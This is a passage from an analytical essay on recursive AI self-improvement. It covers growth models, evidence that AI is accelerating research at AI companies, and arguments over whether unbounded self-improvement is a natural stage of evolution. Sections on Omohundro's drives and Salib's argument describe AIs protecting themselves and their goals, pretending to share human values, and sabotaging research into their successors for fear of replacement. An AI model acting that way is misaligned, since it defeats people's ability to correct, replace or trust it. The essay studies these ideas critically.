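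An agent's ability can stay finite even when the slope is slightly above 1. Suppose its first doubling takes 12 months, its second 6, its third 4, and its $n$th 12/$n$. Its ability grows faster than exponentially, but the total time needed also grows without limit (a thousand doublings take about seven and a half years), so its ability never becomes infinite. In this example, $p$ stays above 1 but approaches it.

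A more serious difficulty is that $p$ depends on how we measure ability. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. Steady doubling means $p$ is 1, but if the same models' scores on an index rose by a fixed number of points a year, $p$ on that scale would be 0. Jafari and colleagues fix a standard scale and argue that rescaling the underlying benchmark losses doesn't change $p$, but this can't be true in general, because even adding a constant to every score changes the slope. Two companies could therefore apply the test honestly to the same models and disagree about whether they were safe.

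*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* offers a different test, modelled on epidemics. A disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. In the same way, self-improvement amplifies itself if a small gain in ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle. The reproduction number is

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is how much a small gain in ability could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and $\sigma$ (here a measure of difficulty, not of substitution) is how much harder the gain makes further progress.

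Suppose a better model could make a company's research 10% more productive, but half the benefit is lost because people can't review the model's work fast enough, and research meanwhile gets 8% harder. Then $R$ is 5/8, and the effect dies out over successive cycles. If the company fixed its review process so that none of the benefit was lost, it would raise $R$ above the threshold, to 10/8, without making its AI any more intelligent, and the effect would then build up.

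Buying more chips or hiring more people can speed up progress without changing $R$. So a company can advance very quickly without amplifying its own gains, or cross the threshold while its progress still looks ordinary. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast gains can compound. With $R = 1.5$ and a three-month cycle, a small lead can grow at most about fivefold in a year.

Companies also learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have an $R$ of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets a further 0.5 from the other's published methods and tools. Their combined $R$ is 1.2, so they amplify improvements that would die out in either one alone. Measurements at a single company could miss this.

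The amplification can also be temporary. In the paper's model, research becomes steadily harder as an approach nears its limit, and $R$ eventually falls below 1. A new approach could raise $R$ again.

### What AI companies have measured

Most of the evidence on this question comes from inside a few companies. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026.

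How much it overstates the gain depends on how researchers use their time. In a note that July, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, considered two extremes. If coding and other research work depend closely on each other, researchers gain little from writing more code alone, and they would write eight times as much only if coding had become at least 23 times as fast. They would spend most of the time saved on other work, and their work overall would be 2.75 times as fast. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend nearly twice as much time coding, and they would need to write only 4.2 times as much code per hour.

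Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent said the latest model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Such answers can be unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small. Experiments can instead understate the benefit of AI. METR (2026) reported in February that its follow-up trial probably did so, because it was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most.

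Tests of individual research skills don't rely on self-reports. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In a safety research project, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak baseline and the best possible result, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring in both cases, and the safety result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

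Choosing what to do next is harder for models. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a better step. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models are becoming useful as a check on human judgement, but these results don't show that they could replace it.

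Even large gains in each skill don't necessarily make overall progress much faster. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code, which is a small-scale example of Thorstad's objection.

To measure overall progress, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing about 15 people and studying unpublished data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the company's models had gained points on a broad index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the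 acceleration.

This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The index consists of well-specified tasks, which may be easier to improve at than ordinary work. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

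If AI really did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall figure:

1. Ability grows through better software and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
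2. Better software requires both researchers and experiments. If they matter equally and the computing for experiments is no more plentiful than before, speeding up software research by some factor takes the square of that factor in labour, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so by now the researchers need a larger boost, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, but reports of this kind have misled people before.

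The estimate is sensitive to each step. Step 1's figure of 2.5 to 3 times assumes that software accounted for between half and two-thirds of past progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in ability in recent years. If software's share was 90%, software had to improve only 2.1 times as fast, and the researchers needed a boost of about 4.5 times before allowing for harder ideas.

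Step 2 assumes that the elasticity of substitution is 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If it were zero, no number of AI researchers could have doubled the pace without more computing for experiments. METR's result is therefore some evidence against a value of zero, unless Anthropic's computing for experiments also grew unusually fast.

Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), however, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of it. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains,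 in an interview covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

The report and the interview can both be right. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep a steady pace, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. Steady progress is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't helping. But the executive's remark tells us little about how much AI helps, because it came without figures, and only the October report contains measurements.

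### One-time and self-sustaining speed-ups

Doubling a company's research speed once doesn't necessarily start a process that keeps accelerating. In the returns model, better tools might double the constant $k$ and leave $r$ unchanged. In the slowing case, each doubling takes 1.3 times as long as the last. If the next doubling would have taken 12 months, it takes 6 with the new tools, and the three after it take 7.8, 10.1 and 13.2 months. The fourth doubling therefore takes longer than the first would have taken without the tools.

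Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI can keep it going without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. They estimate that this requires each extra point on a standard index of AI ability to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents came into use. Dividing 9% by 15% gives an $r$ of roughly 0.6, which is the slowing case.

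The 9% figure is a rough calculation based partly on the sort of self-reports discussed above, and Cunningham and colleagues say it has been rising. They published it in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. That assessment doesn't refute the figure, because a pace that doubled over one year is compatible with either kind of speed-up. Anthropic was also adding computing power that year, so nobody has observed what its AI could do with fixed inputs.

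One reason for the rise may be that companies are still moving work from people to AI. If AI does 80% of the work instantly, research is five times as fast. At 90% it is ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Each task that AI takes over therefore brings a larger gain than the last, which looks like explosive growth. But a company can hand over each task only once, and when none are left, further acceleration depends on how quickly the AIs doing the research improve and how much harder their problems become.

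It is unclear whether an acceleration would run out before or after that point. In a July 2026 note on the economics paper, two of its authors, writing for METR (2026), list things that could end it, including shortages of data, training compute or experiments, and AI turning out to be good only at certain kinds of research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The November assessment of Anthropic likewise found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

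Better algorithms may have contributed more than larger training runs, as Kaplan claims, but researchers found those algorithms while their supply of chips was growing. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. Software might therefore improve much more slowly if the supply of chips stopped growing.

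The cleanest test would be to keep a laboratory's chips and staff constant for several generations of models and see whether each generation took less time to develop than the last. A company competing with others is unlikely to agree to this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest figures that companies could more easily publish: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

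## Whether unbounded self-improvement is a natural stage of development

Some writers expect machines to go on redesigning themselves whatever the returns to research turn out to be, because they see this as the next stage in a history that began with the first living things. They rarely spell out the argument in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Over time, life has gained more and more control over its own design.
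2. Agents that can redesign themselves will want to go on doing so, or competition will favour the ones that do.
3. Nothing will stop the process.
4. So unbounded self-improvement is the next stage in the development of life or technology.

Some add a fifth claim, that people should welcome this stage. That is a value judgement, and it doesn't follow from the other four.

### Butler and Bernal

The idea that machines might evolve is about as old as the theory of evolution. Taylor and Dorin trace debates about self-reproducing machines back to the late 1600s, but the first extended discussions they find of machines that also evolve date from the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

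One of the first came from the English writer Samuel Butler, who was then farming sheep in New Zealand. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in 1863, Butler compared the machines of the day to early forms of life and remarked on how quickly they were developing. He concluded that machines would one day rule the world, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He thought this was only a matter of time, but he didn't welcome it. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. (Butler was a satirist, and it is hard to tell how much of this he meant.)

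In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people redesigning themselves. They would replace their bodies with mechanical parts until little but the brain was left, then connect their brains into larger minds. Bernal saw this as a continuation of evolution, but he thought human psychology might prevent it, because people might lose interest in science or find the change repulsive.

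### Tegmark's three stages

Tegmark's scheme of Life 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 is the best-known modern version. He dates the first stage to about 4 billion years ago and the second to about 100,000 years ago. In the Scientific American extract, he says only that many researchers think the third "may arrive" during the coming century. He also calls it life's "final upgrade" and says life would need it to spread through the cosmos and flourish there for billions of years, which doesn't imply that life will do so.

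Another passage from the book comes closer to a claim about unbounded skill. The economist Robin Hanson quotes it in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, his critical review on Overcoming Bias. Tegmark describes a threshold at which machines become able to design AI. He says that a machine past this threshold could, given enough time and resources, make itself as good at accomplishing any goal as any other intelligent entity. But if every possible entity has some limit, the machine could only match the best of them, so its skill would still be bounded.

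Tegmark doesn't want AI companies to race towards this stage. In November 2026 he signed a statement condemning Anthropic, particularly for its pursuit of recursive self-improvement. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he accuses the company of driving the race while its executives warn that it could produce uncontrollable systems. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, objects more specifically to letting AI systems autonomously improve themselves or build their own successors.

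The institute, which Tegmark chairs, has made that objection its policy. In March it announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a joint statement by a broad coalition of organisations (Hardin 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). One of the declaration's rules is that nobody should design AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve". In September, *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), by the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, called for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.

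Tegmark also told an interviewer in October that superintelligent AI would be a new species, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026). He then asked why people should agree to stop being in charge of the Earth. Someone can consistently think a stage is possible and campaign against reaching it, just as people who think nuclear war is possible campaign to prevent it.

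### Sutton's passage from replication to design

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes much further. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he argues that it is inevitable that AI, or people augmented by AI, will succeed humanity as it is now:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
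2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton also places this succession in a history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. People, animals and plants are *replicators*, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing what makes the child intelligent. Sutton expects people to understand the intelligence they design, and so be able to change it in new ways and at new speeds. He expects the AIs they design to then design other AIs.

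A chain of AIs that design other AIs is recursive, but Sutton's four steps don't imply that it is unbounded. AI could take over from people and then stay forever at a level slightly above theirs. Sutton's first answer was "Then we're done" when Patel asked how AI research would continue once general AI existed.

### Agüera y Arcas on evolutionary transitions

Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter from a book by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, starts from a theory biologists already use. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight *major evolutionary transitions*, from the first molecules enclosed in compartments to human language. In such a transition, things that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce only as a group, the members take on different roles, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. For example, the cells in a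 human body can't live alone, specialise into types such as nerve and muscle, and depend on gene regulation to control what each type does.

Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities and industry to the list and argues that AI is another transition. He sees it as a partnership between people and machines, not a takeover. AI systems depend on human culture, farming and industry even more than people do. Older forms of life also usually survive a transition. Bacteria still thrive alongside animals, and solitary insects alongside ants.

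He thinks transitions are speeding up because each one produces better learners, which are quicker to produce the next. But he expects AI to keep improving exponentially only "for some time", and he thinks rules can prevent harmful uses of it. His account therefore supports the claim that AI belongs to a long history of change, but not the claim that this change will be unbounded.

It is also doubtful whether AI has all three features yet. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes transitions that only change how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new unit for natural selection to act on. AI has clearly changed how people store and pass on information. But people can still have children without AI, so people and AI don't yet reproduce only as a group.

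### Whether history has a direction

Some organisms can now control more of their design than any could 4 billion years ago. The stage argument depends on a stronger claim, that life tends to gain such control and will keep doing so.

Evolution provides little evidence of such a tendency. *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, which identifies five major transitions in animal nervous systems, calls them "cumulative but not progressive". Each transition builds on earlier ones, but later brains aren't better than earlier brains, because each suits a different way of life. The paper adds that major transitions need not be inevitable, and that they can close off possibilities as well as open them. A cell in an animal's body, for example, can't live on its own in a pond. Most organisms have never left Tegmark's first stage, and nothing suggests that they are moving toward the second.

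The ethologist John Richer (2021), in *Will AI create a new form of life?*, objects that Tegmark confuses selection with design. Natural selection has results but no goals, whereas a designer has a goal. Richer compares a swift chasing insects with one that someone has shot. We can describe both flights by where they end, but only the living bird has a goal. We can likewise describe evolution as a path from bacteria to self-designing machines, but that description gives us no reason to expect evolution to continue in that direction.

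Richer also points out that a new form of life needs a replicator, something like a gene that passes from one generation to the next. Tegmark mentions only in passing that the goals people program into an AI might play this role. The need for a replicator matters less for the question of skill, because an agent could improve a great deal without being alive.

The distinction between hardware and software is also a problem. Leonardo Impett, reviewing the book in New Left Review, says that Tegmark takes it from today's computers and numbers his stages like versions of a software product. A laptop can load a new program without changing its chips. But a person who learns French changes the connections between their brain cells, which both store knowledge and help process it, so learning French is partly a hardware change. Bacteria don't fit the distinction neatly either. Many keep pieces of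 DNA from viruses that have attacked them, use these to recognise the same viruses later, and pass them on to their descendants. This is a kind of learning, and it takes place in the part of the bacterium that Tegmark says changes only through evolution.

Tegmark admits that his boundaries are fuzzy, but the distinction works quite well for digital agents, which can change their code without changing their chips. It is much less useful as evidence of a trend from Life 1.0 to Life 3.0, because such a trend exists only to the extent that those stages really differ.

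Tim Tyler, in On Memetics' *Max Tegmark's evolutionary classification scheme* (2017), calls Tegmark's numbering pseudoscientific and complains that he ignores the research on major transitions. Tyler names the stages in his own scheme instead of numbering them, so that he can add more between them. But he accepts ranking living systems by how much intelligent design goes into them, and is willing to call some "higher" than others. A commenter on the post makes a deeper criticism, arguing that most human culture wasn't designed as a whole either, because people contribute billions of small ideas and the ones that work survive. If so, much of the software of Life 2.0 evolved.

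Sutton's distinction between replication and design has a similar weakness. Engineers design the method that trains a neural network, but not the resulting network, and they understand only a little of how it works. Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods that learn for themselves eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. If he is right, the most capable AIs will be the ones whose contents people design least, and they may resemble bred animals as much as engineered structures.

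### Many particular skills

Hanson objects to what he reads as Tegmark's assumption that some simple, undiscovered design would let a machine become more intelligent in general first, and then pick up any particular skill quickly from a little data. Human students, by contrast, mostly learn specific skills and are notoriously bad at applying what they learn in one subject to another. Technology has also mostly advanced in small steps, with no team very far ahead of the rest. Hanson thinks the closest precedent for Tegmark's scenario is the human ability to talk, reason and copy one another. Even that ability didn't appear suddenly, and people took about a million years to dominate the planet.

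Agüera y Arcas believes almost the opposite about learning. He argues that narrow tasks contain the general one, so a large enough model trained only to read handwriting would learn to discuss philosophy if it were trained on enough handwritten essays.

Events since 2017 partly support both of them. A single training method now produces models that can write code, prove theorems and discuss history, a much wider range of abilities than Hanson's account would lead us to expect. But these models needed enormous amounts of text covering those subjects, so they didn't become intelligent first and learn the subjects later.

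If Hanson is right, the main consequence is that self-improvement would be slower. An agent that had to learn every skill separately, from its own data and practice, could still keep learning new ones forever, but an explosion of skills would be unlikely. Hanson also points out that the book contains little about redesigning hardware, even though that ability defines its third stage.

### Whether agents will want to improve

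The stage argument also depends on agents having a reason to improve themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more ability. A chess program would win more games by improving itself, and a coding agent would fix more bugs. Agents with completely different goals should therefore all tend to improve themselves. For similar reasons, they should tend to gather resources, protect themselves and keep their present goals. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless something counteracted them.

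Two of these drives can conflict. A more capable successor might have different goals, so an agent that wants to keep its goals has a reason not to build one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib uses this conflict to challenge the usual assumption that AI would want to improve itself. He argues that an AI would face the same danger from its own successor that people face from AI more intelligent than they are.

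In Salib's example, people train an AI by rewarding it for making paper clips. During training, it makes them by bending metal, and it comes to value bending metal for its own sake. Later, it trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the original reward because it makes more clips. But it is a disaster for the first AI, because it uses up all the metal on casting and may disable the first AI to stop it from interfering.

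Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal in this way. In an experiment that Salib cites, an agent got a reward for opening chests, which each needed a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers put the agent in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Salib considers several ways in which an AI might avoid the problem:

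- **Copying its goals into the successor.** The AI could copy the reward that people programmed, but what it really values is spread over billions of weights, and nobody yet knows how to find it there.
- **Making exact copies of itself.** If each copy wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself, the copies are rivals.
- **Running on faster hardware.** Salib thinks this is less risky. But the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and thinking much faster might change its priorities anyway.

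Salib then asks which of three abilities an AI would develop first: seeing the danger, improving itself, or making a successor share its goals. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody can yet reliably control an AI's goals. If AI develops these abilities in the same order, it will understand the danger by the time it can improve itself, and will hold off until it can make a successor share its goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

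A simple calculation suggests that some agents would improve themselves even at the risk of changing their goals. Suppose an agent expects to make 1 million paper clips by itself. A successor with the same goal would make 10 million, and a successor with another goal would make none. An agent that cares only about the expected number of clips should build the successor if the chance that it keeps the goal is more than 10%. But if there is only enough metal for 1.1 million clips, the chance has to be more than about 91%. So an agent that could achieve much more with a successor has a stronger reason to take the risk than one that could nearly achieve its goal by itself.

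So far there is no sign of the plateau that Salib predicted. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by September 2026, under human supervision. This is evidence that AI systems will help build their successors when people tell them to, but weaker evidence about what they would do if they were free to choose, which is what Salib's prediction concerns. GPT-4 could already explain the danger to him in 2024, but that doesn't mean a model would act on it.

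Sutton raises a related worry about agents that send out copies of themselves to learn and then absorb what the copies bring back. The new material could contain viruses or hidden goals, and he warns that you could "lose your mind" by absorbing it. A cautious agent might therefore limit how much it learns from its copies, which would slow its improvement without ending it.

### Whether competition would favour self-improvement

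Competition might favour agents that redesign themselves, even if most refuse to. Suppose one agent in a thousand improves itself and can therefore double its numbers every month, while the other 999 neither improve nor multiply. The improvers will outnumber the others after ten months.

This calculation assumes that the agents reproduce. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate without any human help, and that recursive self-improvement is not replication. An agent that overwrites its own code a thousand times is still one agent, so natural selection has nothing to act on.

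Requiring no human help is too strict, though. A character in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) points out that red clover can't reproduce without bees, yet nobody denies that it reproduces. People already copy successful AI models onto thousands of machines and abandon the unsuccessful ones.

When people do the copying, they also influence which systems survive. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) discusses a distinction between "breeder" settings, which people control, and open "ecosystem" settings. A company that trains ten versions of a coding agent and keeps the best is like a farmer breeding cows, and it could breed against unwanted self-modification. On the open internet, the programs that spread best would become more common, whether anybody wanted them or not.

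The distinction comes from Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, the last of whom also helped to draw up the list of major transitions. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three defend their warning that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat. Boudry agrees about the threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. Neither side treats such evolution as something people must accept, and Müller and colleagues call for precautions against it.

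Natural selection also favours whatever spreads best, which need not be whatever is most skilful. Bacteria have thrived for 4 billion years without evolving large brains. Similarly, a small program that can run on any phone might outcompete a more skilful one that needs a data centre. Competition between AI companies currently rewards skill because customers pay for it, but only up to the point where a better model is no longer worth the extra cost.

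### Whether people could stop it

People could also decide to stop or slow the process, and many say they want to. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* cites a poll of likely American voters in which 76% agreed that AI systems must not be designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Because the question combined all four, we can't tell how many people object to self-improvement in particular. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) asks governments not to permit fully automated recursive self-improvement unless somebody can monitor and halt it.

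Some heads of AI companies have called for a slower pace as well. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", as the Future of Life Institute points out in its criticism of the company. Anthropic still continued to pursue recursive self-improvement. Such statements show that the people involved see a choice, but the statements aren't binding.

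Sutton starts from the fact that nobody can decide for all of humanity, which makes a permanent, worldwide halt difficult because a single country or company could break it. But people have held back technologies without a world government. Hanson writes in his Overcoming Bias review that excessive regulation has arguably killed nuclear power, which he regrets, although he notes that governments have banned very few military technologies. Both examples are relevant because AI is a civilian technology with military uses.

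How hard it would be for countries to cooperate depends on what each one wants. Salib describes two possibilities. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each country does better by building the technology whatever the others do, so promises to stop tend to fail. In a *stag hunt*, each country would prefer to stop if the others do too, and builds the technology only because it fears they won't. If countries believe uncontrolled AI would probably destroy the winner along with everyone else, they are in a stag hunt, and reliable inspections could be enough to keep them all from building it. If they believe the winner would gain lasting power, they are closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

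AI systems might even help halt self-improvement. Salib suggests that they could cooperate more easily than people can, for example by showing each other their code. If they feared being replaced, they might also sabotage human research into better models, which would stop the process too.

A temporary halt could matter to people alive today, but only a permanent one would rule out unbounded improvement. Conversely, anyone who says the process is inevitable has to explain why no future generation could stop it. Sutton's four steps don't explain this, since people who disagree about how to run the world may still agree that certain outcomes would be disastrous.

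### Stages that end in a plateau

Even if agents reach the stage of redesigning themselves and nobody stops them, their skills might still level off. In many cases, reaching a new stage has not led to unlimited improvement within it.

The solitary ancestors of ants went through a major evolutionary transition when they began to form colonies. Some ants later took up farming, and their lineage has been growing, weeding and feeding fungus underground for more than 50 million years. People have farmed for about 12,000 years and have already developed machinery such as tractors. The ants' farming is an advance on foraging and has improved in some ways over millions of years, but nothing about it suggests unlimited progress.

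Technologies level off too. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 48 kilometres an hour, and by 1958 jet airliners were cruising at about 900. Speed had doubled roughly every 13 years. Airliners in 2026 fly no faster than they did in 1958. If speed had kept doubling at the earlier rate, they would fly at over 30,000 kilometres an hour, faster than a satellite in low orbit. Higher speeds were physically possible, since Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound until 2003. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, fuel is expensive, and too few passengers would pay to arrive sooner.

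Self-redesigning agents could stop improving for equally ordinary reasons long before they reached any physical limit, for example because the next improvement would take too many resources. Richer expects energy to be the obstacle, because an extremely intelligent silicon machine might use too much of it to last. The laws of physics allow far more improvement than that suggests, but they would eventually impose a limit.

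The shrinking time between stages of life doesn't show that a plateau is unlikely. By Tegmark's dates, Life 2.0 took almost 4 billion years to follow Life 1.0, and Life 3.0 will have taken about 100,000 years to follow Life 2.0 if it arrives this century, an interval 40,000 times shorter. If the intervals kept shrinking by that factor, Life 4.0 would arrive two and a half years after Life 3.0, Life 5.0 half an hour later, and infinitely many more stages within the same day. Extrapolating this way is the same mistake as predicting an infinite human population by 2026. Tegmark doesn't make it, because he calls Life 3.0 the final upgrade.

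Two intervals are also too few to establish a trend, and their lengths depend on which events count as stages. People remember recent changes in more detail, so they tend to list more of them. Agüera y Arcas replies that the acceleration is more than an effect of less detailed records of the past, because better learners learn faster. That is a good explanation of why culture changes faster than genes, but it doesn't show how much is left to learn or how hard the rest will be.

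### Whether people should welcome it

Sutton's talk abstract, *The future of AI*, suggests that we can see AI as a step the universe was bound to take, and that if so, we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But something can be natural or inevitable without being a thing we should welcome. Smallpox was natural, and for most of history about half of all children died before they grew up. People were right to change both. Everyone will die eventually, but this is no reason to welcome an early death or to stop looking for cures.

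The philosopher David Hume explained in the eighteenth century why arguments of this kind fail. Premises that only describe how things are can't support a conclusion about how they ought to be without an added premise about values. Here the missing premise would be something like "whatever comes next in the development of the universe is good". Few people would accept that once it is stated, because the next step might be a war or an asteroid impact.

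The word "natural" is ambiguous. Agüera y Arcas writes that it is no more natural for employers to use AI to spy on their workers than it was for factories to employ young children. People chose to do both, and could have chosen otherwise.

Sutton admits in the interview that succession could turn out well or badly, but he offers other reasons to feel positive about it that don't depend on its being inevitable. People have been trying to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so he thinks building one would be a triumph. He also argues that humanity's record is poor enough that we should be open to change, and that it is presumptuous for one species on one planet to demand control over the whole future.

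Patel answers that we would want to know what kind of change it is. A poor record is a reason to look for something better, but it isn't evidence that the next thing will be better. Russians in the early 1900s had good reasons to want rid of the tsar, but they got the Bolshevik revolution. Counting AI systems as our descendants wouldn't be enough either, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand them the future for that reason.

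The comparison with children is stronger. Parents can't control what their children will value, and most don't try to, though they do try to raise them to be honest and kind. Tegmark worries that AI "children" might only pretend to share our values. Hanson jokes in reply that his own children have never proved their loyalty to his values either. He has a point, since every generation has had to hand the world to people it couldn't control. But human children inherit human brains, grow up over many years among people who know them, and never become a million times more powerful than their parents. An AI might have none of these safeguards, so people have much more reason to ask it for proof of loyalty.

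Sutton says that any change should be voluntary. People must then be free to refuse, so he can't consistently hold that succession is inevitable whatever they choose.
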